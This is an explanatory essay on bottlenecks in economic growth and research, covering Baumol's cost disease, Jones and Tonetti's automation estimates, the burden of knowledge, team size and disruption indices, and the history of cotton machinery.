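Suppose a town has 100 workers. Half make shoes and half give lessons, and each produces one pair or one lesson a day. New machines then double what a shoemaker can produce. Competition for workers leads shoe factories to double wages, measured in shoes, and schools have to match them to keep their teachers. A pair of shoes costs the same as before, because each shoemaker earns twice as much but also makes twice as many, while a lesson costs twice as much because teachers still give only one a day.

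If people still want one lesson for each pair of shoes, some shoemakers have to become teachers. This is what happens over four doublings:

| Pairs per shoemaker | Shoemakers | Teachers | Daily output of each product | Growth since the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 16 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

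Everyone earns the same wage, so the teachers' share of the town's costs equals their share of the workforce, which rises from 50 to 94 percent. Output can at most double, which is also the limit Amdahl's formula gives when p is one half. The town still gets richer, because it ends up with nearly twice as many lessons and shoes.

In Baumol's algebra, output per worker in the fast sector grows as e^(rt), and wages grow with it. The cost of one unit is the wage divided by output per worker. This stays constant in the fast sector, at e^(rt)/e^(rt), but rises without limit in the slow sector, where it is e^(rt)/1.

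The shift of workers depends on what people buy. If recordings were a good substitute for lessons, people would switch to them as lessons got more expensive, and teaching would shrink. The slow sector's share of the cost rises only if the elasticity of substitution between the two products is below 1. Baumol's chapter in *Services in Transition* reports some American data that resemble the example in the table, with services taking a growing share of the country's labour while their share of its output did not increase.

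The economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on US industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). Prices did rise faster in industries with slow productivity growth. Those industries' real output also fell relative to the rest, so buyers didn't keep buying the different industries' products in fixed proportions. Outside manufacturing, employment tended to grow more slowly where productivity grew faster. He found that the shift towards slow industries lowered overall productivity growth by about half a percentage point a year. That loss was substantial, but growth stayed far above zero, the rate it eventually reaches in Baumol's model with fixed proportions.

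### Research as the slow sector

Research is mostly human work, so its relative cost can rise too. Baumol and Wolff (1983), in *Feedback from productivity growth to R & D*, described a feedback loop. Research makes industry more productive, which raises wages, and higher wages make research more expensive relative to the goods it helps to improve. If companies respond by buying less research, productivity grows more slowly later on.

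How much rising wages for researchers matter depends on how companies set their budgets. Suppose a company sells 1,000 units a year and spends the value of 100 units on ten researchers. If productivity and wages both double, the researchers cost 200 units, but the company now sells 2,000, so it can keep all ten for the same tenth of its sales. The higher wage becomes a problem if managers respond by cutting staff, or if each further advance takes more researchers than the last, as it has in many industries. In the second case, research has to take a growing share of sales to keep progress steady.

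Nicholas Oulton raised a more general objection to Baumol in *Must the Growth Rate Decline?* (2001). In Baumol's model, the slow sector sells to consumers, but many slow services, such as accounting, mainly serve other businesses. If those services become even slightly more productive, their gains add to the gains of the businesses that buy them, so moving workers into them can raise overall growth. This applies even more strongly to research, because a discovery can keep raising productivity long after the researchers have moved on.

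Some activities use both a fast-improving input and a slow one. Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Wolff called these activities "asymptotically stagnant" in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (1985). One of their examples was computing, where hardware kept getting cheaper but writing software still took a lot of human work.

A hypothetical research project spends $90 on computing and $10 on staff. The price of computing halves every two years, wages rise 3 percent a year, and the project always needs the same amount of both. After ten years the computing costs $2.80 and the staff $13.40, so the total has fallen from $100 to about $16. After another ten years the computing costs nine cents and the staff about $18, so the total has started to rise. Someone who saw only the first decade would think research was rapidly getting cheaper.

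Laboratories buy more computing when it gets cheaper, which slows the decline in computing's share of their costs. In the US economy as a whole, greater use of computers hasn't stopped the decline. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers have become much more powerful and common, but their price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

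### Machines and people since 1950

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research laboratories appeared earlier.) Their paper is a preliminary draft from March 2026, and they warn that its numbers may change.

In the model, output requires many tasks, and companies assign each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 in the main estimates. Each task is therefore a weak link, meaning that nothing can be produced without it and doing it poorly limits total output.

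Their first result is surprising. The act of switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity, because companies switch at the moment when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and a person doing the same task would have improved much less. This gives a simple formula:

productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income × gap)

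"Productivity growth" here is growth in output beyond what extra workers and capital explain. The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity on all tasks. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the estimates are a baseline of at most −0.1 percent a year, a machine share of 35 percent and a gap of at least 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the 1.2 percent annual productivity growth in the official statistics. The gap was above 3 points in every sector studied, and 9.5 points in computers and electronics.

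These figures support the claim that human work barely sped up, but only for workers with similar schooling, because the official statistics had already removed the effect of rising education. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate today would do much better than one from 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

They then estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The reason is cost disease. Machines would have done their fixed set of tasks so cheaply that their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements to them would have been worth almost nothing.

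In reality, companies kept giving machines new tasks, and machines' share of income rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023, so people did not take a growing share of costs in the economy as a whole. If the list of tasks people do stays fixed, slow human work becomes more expensive relative to machine work, but automation keeps shortening that list. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds something similar in a theoretical model where machines improve by accumulating data. When tasks are complements in this model, the spread of automation outweighs cost disease and machines' share of income rises.

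The computer industry fits this account less well. Stopping automation there in 1987 would have removed at least 20 percent of its productivity growth, compared with at least 50 percent in retail, software and car making. The baseline could be as high as 9 of the industry's 12.8 points of annual growth. Jones and Tonetti can't tell how much of that baseline came from better human work and how much from other causes, such as better product quality. Their history is therefore stronger evidence about the economy in general than about chips.

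### Dates from an AI research tool

All this depends on knowing when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to search the literature. They first asked it to list about a hundred essential tasks in an industry, limited to tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. Then they asked what fraction of each task was automated in selected years and averaged the answers, weighting every task equally. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

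The published instructions are a bit rough. The ones for car making tell the AI to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, which is apparently left over from the agriculture instructions. The estimates don't yet come with a margin of error, but the plan is to refine the instructions and repeat the queries many times to measure it.

The dates matter because nobody can directly observe how much people have improved at each task. Jones and Tonetti start from growth in output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, which was 2.3 percent a year. Some of that growth came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. To calculate this part, they divide the automation rate, the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, by 1 minus the elasticity. In the baseline, an automation rate of 1.7 percent gives 1.7/0.7,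 or about 2.4 percentage points, which leaves −0.1 points for people's improvement at each task.

A modest change in the automation rate makes a big difference to the gap. In February, Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised a talk in which Jones and Tonetti put the rate at about 2 percent and the gap at 5 points. The March formula also gives a gap of 5 points when the rate is 2 percent, so the change in the rate is enough to explain the drop to 3.6 points.

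If the true rate were half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap for private business would be 0.1 points, and the baseline could account for nearly all productivity growth. Changing the elasticity has a smaller effect. Lowering it to 0.1 cuts the gap to 2.2 points and the growth lost by stopping automation to 57 percent.

I trust the direction of these results more than their size. Plenty of other evidence shows that machines improved faster than unaided people. But the 87 percent figure depends on ChatGPT having dated a long list of tasks roughly correctly, and it could easily have mistaken the year a machine became available for the year most companies used it.

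### Unlimited software and two possible futures

Charles Jones (2026) makes the same case for a wider audience in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

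Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that many inventions since the 1870s automated parts of research, yet average American incomes kept growing at about 2 percent a year. In a May 2026 talk of the same title, Jones added that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, steady growth is compatible with strong feedback from inventions to research, because harder problems could have cancelled it out.

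Jones and Tonetti illustrate weak links by supposing that software became free and unlimited. Their calculation is equivalent to the earlier formula for people who can't move between tasks, with shares of income in place of shares of time. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so making it unlimited would add about 2 percent to GDP with an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1 percent with their preferred 0.3. Making all cognitive work unlimited, which they put at a third of GDP, would add about 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.3.

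The second figure seems too low to me, because the formula leaves everyone who used to do cognitive work idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs would double, and output in the same model would rise by nearly 50 percent. The formula also holds today's tasks fixed, so it omits anything unlimited software might contribute to inventing better machines.

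In their simulations, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. In the slower simulation, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with steady growth.

Whether machines will eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the first 75 years, but an enormous difference after that. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year based on introspection. Nearly all income then goes to human workers, as in the town with 94 teachers.

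In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means the model no longer describes reality, but the acceleration before it is meaningful. Even if the model is otherwise right, these dates are probably too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about double the actual trend.

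These forecasts are still changing. In his May talk, Charles Jones showed a revised fast case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The slow case had hardly changed.

### How soon machines could do the last tasks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it is very informative about AI. Coey objects to how the model handles innovation, not to the elasticity. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to concentrate research on the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so AI can speed up its own development only by making the whole economy richer.

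Both criticisms seem right and suggest that progress could be faster than in the slow simulation. Coey adds that AI might change how research works, for instance by helping scientists combine earlier findings, so parameters estimated from past data may no longer apply.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input beside people and machines. This might change less than it seems to, because software that does a task without human help already counts as a machine in the model. Digital workers would speed up growth only if companies could multiply them faster than other machines, or if they could do tasks that no machine can do yet. Coey points out that AI often helps a person do a task better without taking it over. The model rules this out, although it would directly speed up the slow human steps.

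In a July 2026 essay on the blog Bayesian Investor, a writer who heard Charles Jones speak expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than double the revised fast case. The writer thinks that AI has become general enough to break the historical pattern, and that robots will be able to do most human physical work by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly reflect such a change.

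Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still care for dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens. But Bayesian Investor expects AI to be better than people by around 2030 at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires.

The essay's main evidence is AI's rapid improvement at cognitive tasks, including METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Those measurements mostly cover software, so they are weak evidence about physical work such as rewiring a building. Charles Jones's example of slow progress is the self-driving car, which was still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. This is also limited evidence, because most of those years came before today's general-purpose AI.

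Even if machines eventually do everything, the last tasks may take a long time to automate. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly at first, then ever more slowly. But Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

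Bayesian Investor goes too far in claiming that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If machines did every task, the tasks that improved slowest would take a growing share of the cost, as the teachers did. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to be one of the limits after 2030, and an energy shortage would hold back growth only if the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs were low.

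## Human limits in research: learning, attention and working together

Jones and Tonetti estimated that people have barely improved at the tasks they still do. In research, this may be partly because the job keeps getting harder. Each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last, more papers to keep up with and usually more colleagues to work with. AI could remove some of these difficulties much more easily than others.

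### More to learn before starting

Before physicists can discover something new, they have to learn much of what earlier physicists found, and the amount to learn grows as the field advances. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that newcomers can respond by studying for longer or specializing more narrowly. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and narrower specialists need colleagues for everything outside their subject.

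Jones's data on inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors were older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. (The average US patent listed 1.7 inventors in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000.) Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge were also more specialised and relied more on teams, but they were hardly any older at their first invention than inventors elsewhere, which fits the theory slightly less well. Jones suggests that people entering these fields choose a narrower subject instead of studying for longer.

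In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones found a similar delay among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors. They were much less productive at young ages than their predecessors a century earlier, and they didn't make up for it later in life. The delay was closely related to the age at which they finished their doctorates.

Suppose a research career runs from 25 to 65. Five more years of study would remove an eighth of it, and a larger share of its output if people do their best work young. That loss could explain only a little of the fall in research productivity. Newer research described in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* disputes that fall.

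Besides causing delay, specialisation may make it harder for researchers to do high-impact work in new areas. In his talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones described a study by Hill and colleagues that compared researchers' new papers and patents with their earlier work. The further people moved from what they had done before, the less likely their new work was to have a large impact. This penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. To illustrate the growing need for teams, Jones said that the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane as a pair, while designing and manufacturing a modern airliner's engines takes people from 30 PhD disciplines.

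The essay *against the burden of knowledge* argues that progress often makes old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers once spent a lifetime mastering Ptolemy's system, in which the planets circle the Earth on complicated paths. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, his successors could improve on his model without learning most of Ptolemy's. A commenter replied that Ptolemy is an extreme case, since schools still teach Newton's mechanics even though Einstein's is more accurate. The commenter added that anyone developing a new theory has to master the old one to explain why the new one is better. That seems right, so a simpler theory mostly helps the people who come after its discoverer.

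The essay is more convincing about tools. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without learning how chips are made, and scientists use electron microscopes that they could not build. Specialists have built their knowledge into tools that other people can use without understanding it. This has limits, because a physicist who wants to revise a theory still has to understand it.

The essay's other explanation is that academic institutions have decayed. Cautious funders and reviewers may favour older researchers, narrow careers and labour-intensive projects, which would produce much the same data. But this explains the patent data less well, because many patents come from companies, and inventors' teams have also grown and inventors face the same rising penalty for changing fields. Another commenter asked whether ageing populations could account for the rising age of discoverers. They could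 raise the average, but they wouldn't by themselves explain Jones's finding that people have become less productive when young.

### More ideas than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Thomas Edison, for example, combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. Inventors can then use each success in further combinations, so the supply of possible ideas grows faster and faster.

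*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives a worked example. A field starts with 100 ideas, which make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of pairs are useful, researchers who test them all find 49 new ideas. They then have 149 ideas and 6,076 untested pairs. The last column of the table shows the same field if its researchers can test at most 10,000 pairs per round.

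| Round | Ideas at the start, with unlimited testing | New pairs to test | Ideas at the start, with at most 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 149 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 209 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 309 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 409 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 509 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 609 |

For the first three rounds the limit hardly matters. After that, the number of new ideas explodes for the researchers who can test everything, while the others find 100 per round no matter how many combinations are untested. They can speed up only by testing more. In Weitzman's model, new ideas make the economy richer and some of the extra income pays for more testing, so growth can settle at a steady rate. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by the ability to generate ideas than by the ability to process them into usable form.

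"Processing" covers laboratory work and money as well as human attention. If each test costs $1 million, as in the essay's example, the whole US economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year, which is plenty for the sixth round but far too few for the seventh. So the model doesn't show that human thinking is the scarce part. Another model in the essay, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, does assume this. As the number of possibilities grows, researchers gradually lose the ability to sort through them, and progress slows.

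Good judgement saves researchers a lot of testing. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never even occur to an inventor. AI researchers call a similar ability "research taste", or skill at choosing problems and experiments worth pursuing. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* also treats the number of combinations as practically infinite and the ability to process them as the limit. In the essay's account of his model, researchers sort through the combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones.

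In his model, better ideas also become harder to find. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, about one new combination in six beats a technology that is one standard deviation above the average. Fewer than one in 3 million beat a technology that is five standard deviations above the average. The number of combinations grows fast enough to compensate, so growth stays steady. If researchers had to spend resources examining every combination, growth would slow.

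### Papers competing for readers

Other researchers also have to notice a new idea before they can build on it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this gets harder as fields grow. Overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors tie their work closely to famous papers. New ideas also compete. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile, where grains dropped slowly can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but grains dropped quickly cause many small slides that interfere with each other.

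They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The table shows their estimates for fields of different sizes. A "disruptive" paper is one that later authors tend to cite without citing the work it built on.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
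| Share that rank in the most disruptive 5 percent | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Correlation between this year's and next year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |

Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent. In small fields, papers that became classics typically took about nine years to do so. In the largest fields, the few that became classics took less than a year, which suggests that readers rarely discovered them gradually through other papers.

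Some of this could happen without any shortage of attention. In a small field, even a leading paper may get only a few citations a year, so chance alone can change the rankings. But chance doesn't easily explain why veteran researchers cited the best-known papers more often as their fields grew. They had already learned their subjects, so crowding is a plausible reason for the change. Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond that of the passage of time, though they say they can't rule out other causes.

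Search engines help people find papers on a topic they have already chosen, but are less help in deciding which unfamiliar ideas deserve attention. Chu and Evans suspect that online access may have made the problem worse by blurring the journal rankings that used to guide readers. Researchers may have adapted by splitting large fields into smaller communities that can keep up with their own work. The study can't show whether this has happened, because nobody yet has a precise enough way to sort that many papers into such small groups.

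### Communication and duplicated effort

A team can know and read more than any one person, but its members have to keep each other informed. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now known as Brooks's law. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to.

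A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225. Suppose every pair needs to talk for half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. In the smaller team, each person spends two hours talking, which leaves the team 190 hours a week for everything else. In the larger one, each person spends 24.5 hours talking, which leaves the team 775 hours. Ten times as many people get only about four times as much done. A team of 40 would have 820 hours left, so adding the last ten people reduces the total.

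Organisations avoid losing most of this time because not everyone needs to talk to everyone. If the 50 people form ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls to 145. The group then has 1,855 hours left, nearly ten times as many as a single team of five. This works well if each team can work on its own part of the problem independently. If one team's results keep changing what another should do, each change has to be passed on through two leaders, and people may waste days on work that no longer makes sense.

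Researchers who don't talk to each other may duplicate work. Suppose a problem has ten equally promising approaches, and each researcher picks one at random. Five researchers will try an average of 4.1 different approaches, and ten will try 6.5. Doubling the number of researchers therefore increases the number of approaches they try by only 59 percent.

Economists often include this in growth models by making progress proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually assume a value between about 0.5 and 1:

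| Exponent | Progress with 2 times as many researchers | Progress with 10 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |

A single exponent is a rough approximation. In the example with ten approaches, the exponent is 0.67 when the number of researchers doubles from five to ten, but 0.43 when it doubles again to 20, because few untried approaches remain. Some duplication is also useful, since two laboratories that independently get the same result have checked each other's work.

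The exponent λ applies to adding researchers, not to making them faster. If ten researchers could think and work twice as fast, they would do twice as much research per year whatever the value of λ. Hiring ten more would usually increase output by less.

### Large and small teams

Research teams have grown in almost every field. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment can't be the only reason, because the share of mathematics papers with more than one author also rose, from 19 to 57 percent. Papers by teams also get more citations than solo papers. In the 1950s the most highly cited papers were more likely to come from solo authors, but by 2000 a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

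So teams have been worthwhile despite the effort of coordinating them. But a paper can collect many citations either by opening a new subject or by developing an existing one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared more than 50 million teams and found that small teams tended to introduce new ideas and large ones to develop them. If that is right, the growth of teams could make new directions rarer even while researchers publish more.

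The finding depends on the disruption index, which Chu and Evans also used. It sorts later papers into three groups. A is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper together with at least one reference, and C is the number that cite only the references. The score is

(A − B) / (A + B + C)

and runs from −1 to 1. If A is 60, B is 20 and C is 120, the score is 40/200, or 0.2. Now suppose the authors had cited one more well-known paper. Ten of the 60 papers in group A also cite it, so they move to group B, and another 100 papers join group C. The score falls to 20/300, or about 0.07, although the discovery is exactly the same.

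Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams' apparent advantage in disruption scores arises mostly because they cite fewer references. In about 47 million publications, the average score fell steeply as the number of references rose to about 30, for teams of every size. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher.

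This test has a weakness too, because deleting references raises a paper's score and the larger teams' papers lost more of them. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion also changes which references remain, and they don't treat the result as proof of a causal effect. They also use a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. By this measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The new index was also better at distinguishing Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones.

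Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defend the original finding, which Wu helped to produce. One of their examples is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that appears in extremely cold gases. Another group had just achieved it with rubidium, and this paper reported doing so with sodium on a much larger scale. The old index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits an advance on someone else's discovery, while the new one gives it +0.61. Lin and colleagues found that 106 of the 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index had positive scores on the new one.

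Famous papers score high on the new index almost automatically. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both, so the paper scores at least 0.8 against that reference, even if it only extended the earlier work. Most references have few citations, so a famous paper's average across its references is usually high. This makes the index's success with Nobel-winning papers less impressive, and it may also help explain the result for larger teams, whose papers attract more citations.

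Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references. Papers by several authors were still more likely than solo papers to have scores in the lowest 5 percent on the old index, which indicate that a paper strongly developed earlier work. But this test doesn't cover the disruptive end, where larger teams could also be overrepresented. The evidence is too weak to say whether large or small teams are more disruptive. It would also be hard to infer from either result what happens when a team grows, because people choose a team's size to suit the project.

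Researchers have also used the disruption index to argue that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) attributes much of that trend to changes in citation practice, such as longer reference lists. After a correction, it finds that disruptiveness has risen since 2011. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to faulty records. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, the paper automatically scores 1, because no later paper can share its references. The average score then falls as such gaps become rarer. These problems cast doubt on Chu and Evans's disruption figures, but not on their findings about the concentration of citations, which don't use the index.

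### Researchers that can be copied

AI could avoid most of the burden of knowledge. Every copy of a trained AI system starts with everything the original learned, whereas each new human researcher has to start from the beginning. Benjamin Jones notes that AI models have in effect read all the available text, so they can combine ideas from more fields than one person could master. He expects human teams to get smaller as researchers use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. He also warns that people have trouble checking AI's answers outside their own expertise, which is where a small team would rely on it most.

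Copies of an AI system would still have to learn about discoveries made after their training, and things experienced researchers know but have never written down. But a developer could teach this to one system and then copy it, instead of training every researcher separately.

AI systems could also read every new paper in a large field, which would give unknown authors a better chance of being read. But they couldn't examine every combination of ideas. Just 266 ideas can form about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl therefore expect even a very capable AI to reach a limit eventually, although it might speed up discovery a great deal before then. Like people, it would need good research taste because it couldn't try everything, and someone or something would still have to test its choices. If people went on deciding which results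 deserved attention, a large increase in papers written by AI would make their job harder.

Copying helps least with coordination. Fifty machines form 1,225 pairs, just as 50 people do, although each exchange could be much faster. Identical copies might duplicate more work than people do. In the example with ten approaches, if all the copies judged the same approach best, they would try only that one. A developer could assign them different approaches, or run fewer copies at a higher speed.

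## How the limit moves when one step is sped up

An AI system that learned a whole field instantly would speed up research only until something else ran short. In any process with several necessary steps, once people speed up the slowest step, another becomes the slowest.

Suppose a laboratory can design 10 new materials a week, make 15 and test 40. It finishes 10 a week, because nobody can make or test a material that has no design yet. If a new tool makes design ten times as fast, the laboratory can design 100 materials a week but still make only 15, so it finishes 15. To finish more, it has to make them faster. The table shows what happens if it speeds up each step tenfold in turn.

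| Latest step to speed up | Can design | Can make | Can test | Finishes per week | Slowest step now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 40 | 10 | Design |
| Design | 100 | 15 | 40 | 15 | Making |
| Making | 100 | 150 | 40 | 40 | Testing |
| Testing | 100 | 150 | 400 | 100 | Design |

The first tenfold improvement raises output by only 50 percent, the second by 167 percent and the third by 150 percent.

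If each finished material is worth $1,000, the ability to design one more a week is worth $1,000 a week at first, and extra capacity for making or testing is worth nothing. Once the laboratory can design 15 a week, more design capacity is worth nothing, and the ability to make one more material a week is worth $1,000 a week. Once it can make 40 a week, only extra testing capacity is worth anything. The change is usually more gradual than this, because some staff can move to whichever step is limiting output. Spare capacity can also be useful later. The laboratory has no immediate use for 85 of its 100 designs a week, but the extra design capacity lets output reach 100 once making and testing can also handle that many.

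### Imbalances and reverse salients

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asked why inventors work on some problems and not others. He argued that an imbalance between two steps is a better explanation than the wish to cut costs. Companies always want to cut costs, so that wish can't explain why they tackle a particular problem at a particular time. When two steps are out of balance, engineers can easily see which one is holding them back, and they can't fully benefit from one improvement until they make another.

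In the early 1890s, bicycle makers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with tools that worked faster than the drills they used on the inside. They then sped up the drilling to match, using a drill with a channel that carried oil to cool the cutting edges and clear away chips. Gunmakers already used such drills for barrels, so the bicycle makers only had to adapt one.

At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed high-speed steel tools that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute. The previous maximum for heavy cuts was about 20. Existing lathes couldn't run that fast or withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned them almost completely. They also added improvements that the new steel didn't require, such as gears that let the operator change speed with a lever. Rosenberg thought solutions typically went beyond the original problem in this way, since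 the size of a discovery needn't match the size of the problem that prompted it.

The historian Thomas Hughes called the lagging part of a growing system a "reverse salient". The term comes from warfare, where it describes a section of an advancing army that has fallen behind the rest of the front (strategy+business). *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) uses ships as an example. Iron hulls and electric motors disturbed magnetic compasses, and as naval guns gained range, compass errors made them miss by more. Elmer Sperry and other inventors worked on the problem with money from the arms race before the First World War. By the eve of the war, several had introduced gyrocompasses, which don't depend on magnetism.

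The systems Hughes describes include organisations as well as machines. Sperry rarely found a manufacturer willing to abandon its existing products for his inventions, so he often had to set up a company too. Even after someone has solved the technical problem, the lack of a business to make the technology may therefore delay it.

Both historians explain where inventors direct their effort better than when they succeed. Rosenberg conceded that historical examples by themselves prove nothing, and in one of his examples, the sequence stopped. Sixteenth-century armourers tried to keep up with firearms, but armour that could stop a bullet was too heavy. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the mid-seventeenth century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

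### Cotton from the flying shuttle to the power loom

The most famous sequence of this kind comes from the British cotton industry. Workers first carded raw cotton, brushing the fibres into a loose, even mass. They then spun it into yarn, wove the yarn into cloth, and bleached, dyed or printed the cloth.

The usual story starts in 1733, when John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which helped a weaver work faster and make wider cloth. Hand spinners couldn't keep up, so yarn ran short. Lumen Learning's *Technological Developments in Textiles* gives 1764 as the year James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin eight or more threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame followed in 1769 and Samuel Crompton's mule in 1779. Spinners now made more yarn than weavers could use, and in 1785 Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom.

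| What got faster | What ran short | First machine to relieve it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving, from 1733 | Yarn | Jenny, 1764 | 31 years |
| Spinning, from 1764 | Weavers | Power loom, 1785 | 21 years after the jenny, 6 after the mule |

These delays are measured only up to the first machine, and early machines did much less than later ones. Hargreaves's first jenny had eight spindles, but by the early 1780s one worker could operate a jenny with 80. According to World History Encyclopedia, the mule eventually had up to 1,320 spindles and needed three workers, or 440 spindles per worker. Power looms spread slowly. *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914* reports that they had almost completely replaced hand looms in America by 1860, 75 years after Cartwright's invention.

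Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the abundant yarn of the 1780s led to more hand weaving and raised weavers' earnings in the 1790s. Higher earnings made each hour of weaving that a machine saved worth more, so even fairly inefficient power looms could be profitable. Those earnings came too late to explain Cartwright's first loom, but they help explain why people kept developing the power loom.

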